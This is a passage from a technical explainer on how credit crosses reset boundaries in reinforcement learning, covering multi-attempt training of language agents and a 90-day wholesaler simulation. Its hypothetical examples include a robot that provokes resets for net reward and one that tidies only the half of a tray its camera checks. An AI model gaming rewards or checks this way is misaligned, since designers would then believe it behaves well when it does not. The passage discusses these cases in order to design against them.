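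If credit crosses from one episode to the next, resets can train a robot to be careless. Suppose a worker tidies the tray after a fraction ε of training episodes. Gentle handling then loses 1 point now and gains only 4(1 − ε) later, so rough handling is better once ε exceeds 3/4. A robot trained with a worker who tidies that often will leave a mess for customers who have no such worker. *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (2026) avoids this kind of distortion in simple tasks. Its method makes no update across a reset and, where it stores past steps, computes their value from the state that would have followed without the reset. Random resets then change which situations the agent practises without changing which policy is best.

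A reset that responds to the robot's behaviour also gives the robot an incentive to trigger it. Suppose the robot loses 2 points for dropping a part on the floor, but a worker then comes and tidies everything. If the robot's tray is scattered and the tidying lets it earn 4 more points, it gains 2 points overall by dropping a part. The designer can prevent this by deducting the real cost of each reset from the reward.

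### Training several attempts as one unit

A language-model agent can learn within its memory from one attempt to the next, if training rewards it for attempts that pay off later. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, train on groups of up to three attempts at the same task. After a failure, the agent writes a reflection and starts again from the same initial state. Only its memory connects the attempts. For an action at step t of attempt n, the return is

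G = (later reward in attempt n) + γ_traj · (return of attempt n+1) + γ_traj² · (return of attempt n+2) + …

where γ_traj discounts between attempts. The default is 0.6, which would be enough to favour cooperation in the cooperation test.

Suppose a direct attempt at a puzzle has a 30% chance of success, even after earlier direct attempts have failed. Using the first attempt to explore never solves the puzzle, but it raises the chance of success on later attempts to 80%. Training on single attempts favours the direct approach. Over three attempts with γ_traj at 0.6, exploring first is worth 0.54 and direct attempts 0.48, so training favours exploring. With γ_traj at 0.4, it favours direct attempts.

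Jiang and colleagues compared their method with ordinary reinforcement learning on a small language model, using the same number of attempts per update. Their method raised success rates by 11 percentage points on the puzzle game Sokoban, 14 on Minesweeper and 19 on a simulated shopping site. These gains are good evidence that agents can learn to act in ways that improve their later attempts. They do not show that the method handles lasting changes to the outside world, because the environment restarts for each attempt.

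*MAGE* (2026) rewards improvement, meaning the return of each attempt minus that of the attempt before. A high return on an early attempt therefore raises the reward for that attempt but lowers the reward for the next. With a discount of γ_traj between attempts, an early action's effect on the return of its own attempt counts only 1 − γ_traj as much, which is 40% when γ_traj is 0.6 and nothing when it is 1. A designer who cares about every attempt should check that early scores do not fall as improvement rises.

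Memory also limits how many attempts fit in a unit. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) reports that its base model could read only 32,000 tokens at a time, which kept interactions short. The paper also calls for better long-term credit assignment.

### Consequences that arrive weeks later

*Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) studies effects that persist in the environment. In its simulation, a language model buys produce for a wholesaler over 90 days. Each morning starts a new conversation, and the model keeps only a notebook from earlier ones. Customers who receive short deliveries order less in the following weeks, and emergency purchases use up cash needed for later stock. The score is the profit for the whole quarter.

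Of 16 leading models, only three earned more on average than a fixed buying rule. Customers reacted to short deliveries in 323 quarters. Models wrote down the connection in 21% of those quarters, but in under 4% of the 323 did they also protect all their customers within three days of writing it down.

The researchers, from Oro AI, then tried to train a smaller open model. Rewarding it for daily restocking raised its daily scores but lowered the 90-day profit, because orders, stock and cash carry over from one morning to the next. Copying the actions of successful runs also failed. Their final method restores the business to its exact condition on one morning between day 60 and day 85, then runs four continuations to the end of the quarter. All four have the same history and future chance events, so differences in profit come from what the model does after that morning. This removes much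 of the noise that makes long episodes require so much computation.

A continuation earned a reward of 1 if it made more profit than the original run from that morning, and 0 otherwise. Rewarding profit in dollars worked worse. A crashed run counted as a loss of $65,000, so one crash made the other three continuations look excellent even when they had done poorly. The 0-or-1 reward avoids this but doesn't reflect the size of a gain.

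In a business held out for testing, the trained model withdrew protection from customers about once per quarter, compared with almost six times before training. Quarters with losses above $10,000 fell from 3 in 12 to 1 in 12. Average profit rose by $1,489 (standard error $1,133), with a 95% interval from a fall of about $700 to a rise of about $3,700. The model still lost $4,495 per quarter. These results come from one company's preprint and one simulated line of business, and they are better evidence of more consistent behaviour than of higher profit. The training also started no earlier than day 60, so it did not directly credit early decisions for their effects two months later.

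### Rewarding one later effect and no others

Some designers want part of what each approach offers. The owner of the sorting robot wants tidy trays but doesn't want the robot to influence later episodes in other ways. She can keep the episodes separate for training and add the value of a tidy tray to the current episode's reward. If the grader gives 4 points for a tidy tray at the end, gentle handling earns 14 points from a tidy start and rough handling earns 11. The robot learns to be gentle even though its updates use no reward from later episodes.

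This works only for effects that the designer can foresee, measure and weight correctly. If the bonus were less than 1 point, the robot would stay rough, and if the camera checked only half the tray, the robot would learn to tidy only that half. But the list of rewarded effects stays short enough to inspect, whereas joining episodes makes it open-ended.

The table matches each aim and open route to a remedy. A run may need several rows at once.

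| Aim | Route still open | Remedy | Remaining assumption | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Confinement** | Files, services or objects persist | Full reset and separate copies | The reset covers everything the policy can change | A carryover test finds a difference |
| **Confinement** | Nobody can reset the shared system | Per-episode returns, termination at the boundary, a baseline fixed in advance | No other part of the algorithm carries credit across | The policy gives up reward to help later episodes |
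| **Confinement** | An outer loop selects among learners | Context swapping, or scoring from a standard start | Copies do not affect each other, and effects fade before a learner returns | Learners cooperate in the cooperation test |
| **Confinement** | People react to predictions | Training only on randomly hidden answers | The grader is secure, and no other system answers the same question | Published forecasts come true even where publication should change the outcome |
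| **Long-run reward** | Effects last a few episodes | Longer episodes, or several attempts as one unit | The effects fit inside the unit | Behaviour worsens just before the boundary |
| **Long-run reward** | Effects have no natural end | Average reward | The system can always recover | One accident lowers the average for good |
| **Long-run reward** | Resets are costly and rare | Targeted resets, with their cost in the reward | Credit does not depend on help that deployment lacks | Success decays after each reset, or the policy provokes resets |
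| **Long-run reward** | Effects appear after weeks | Continuations from restored states | The restored state is complete, and the effects appear before scoring | Daily scores rise while the final result falls |
| **Both, in part** | One known effect matters | A reward for that effect within the episode | The designer can measure and price it | The measured effect improves while the real one does not |
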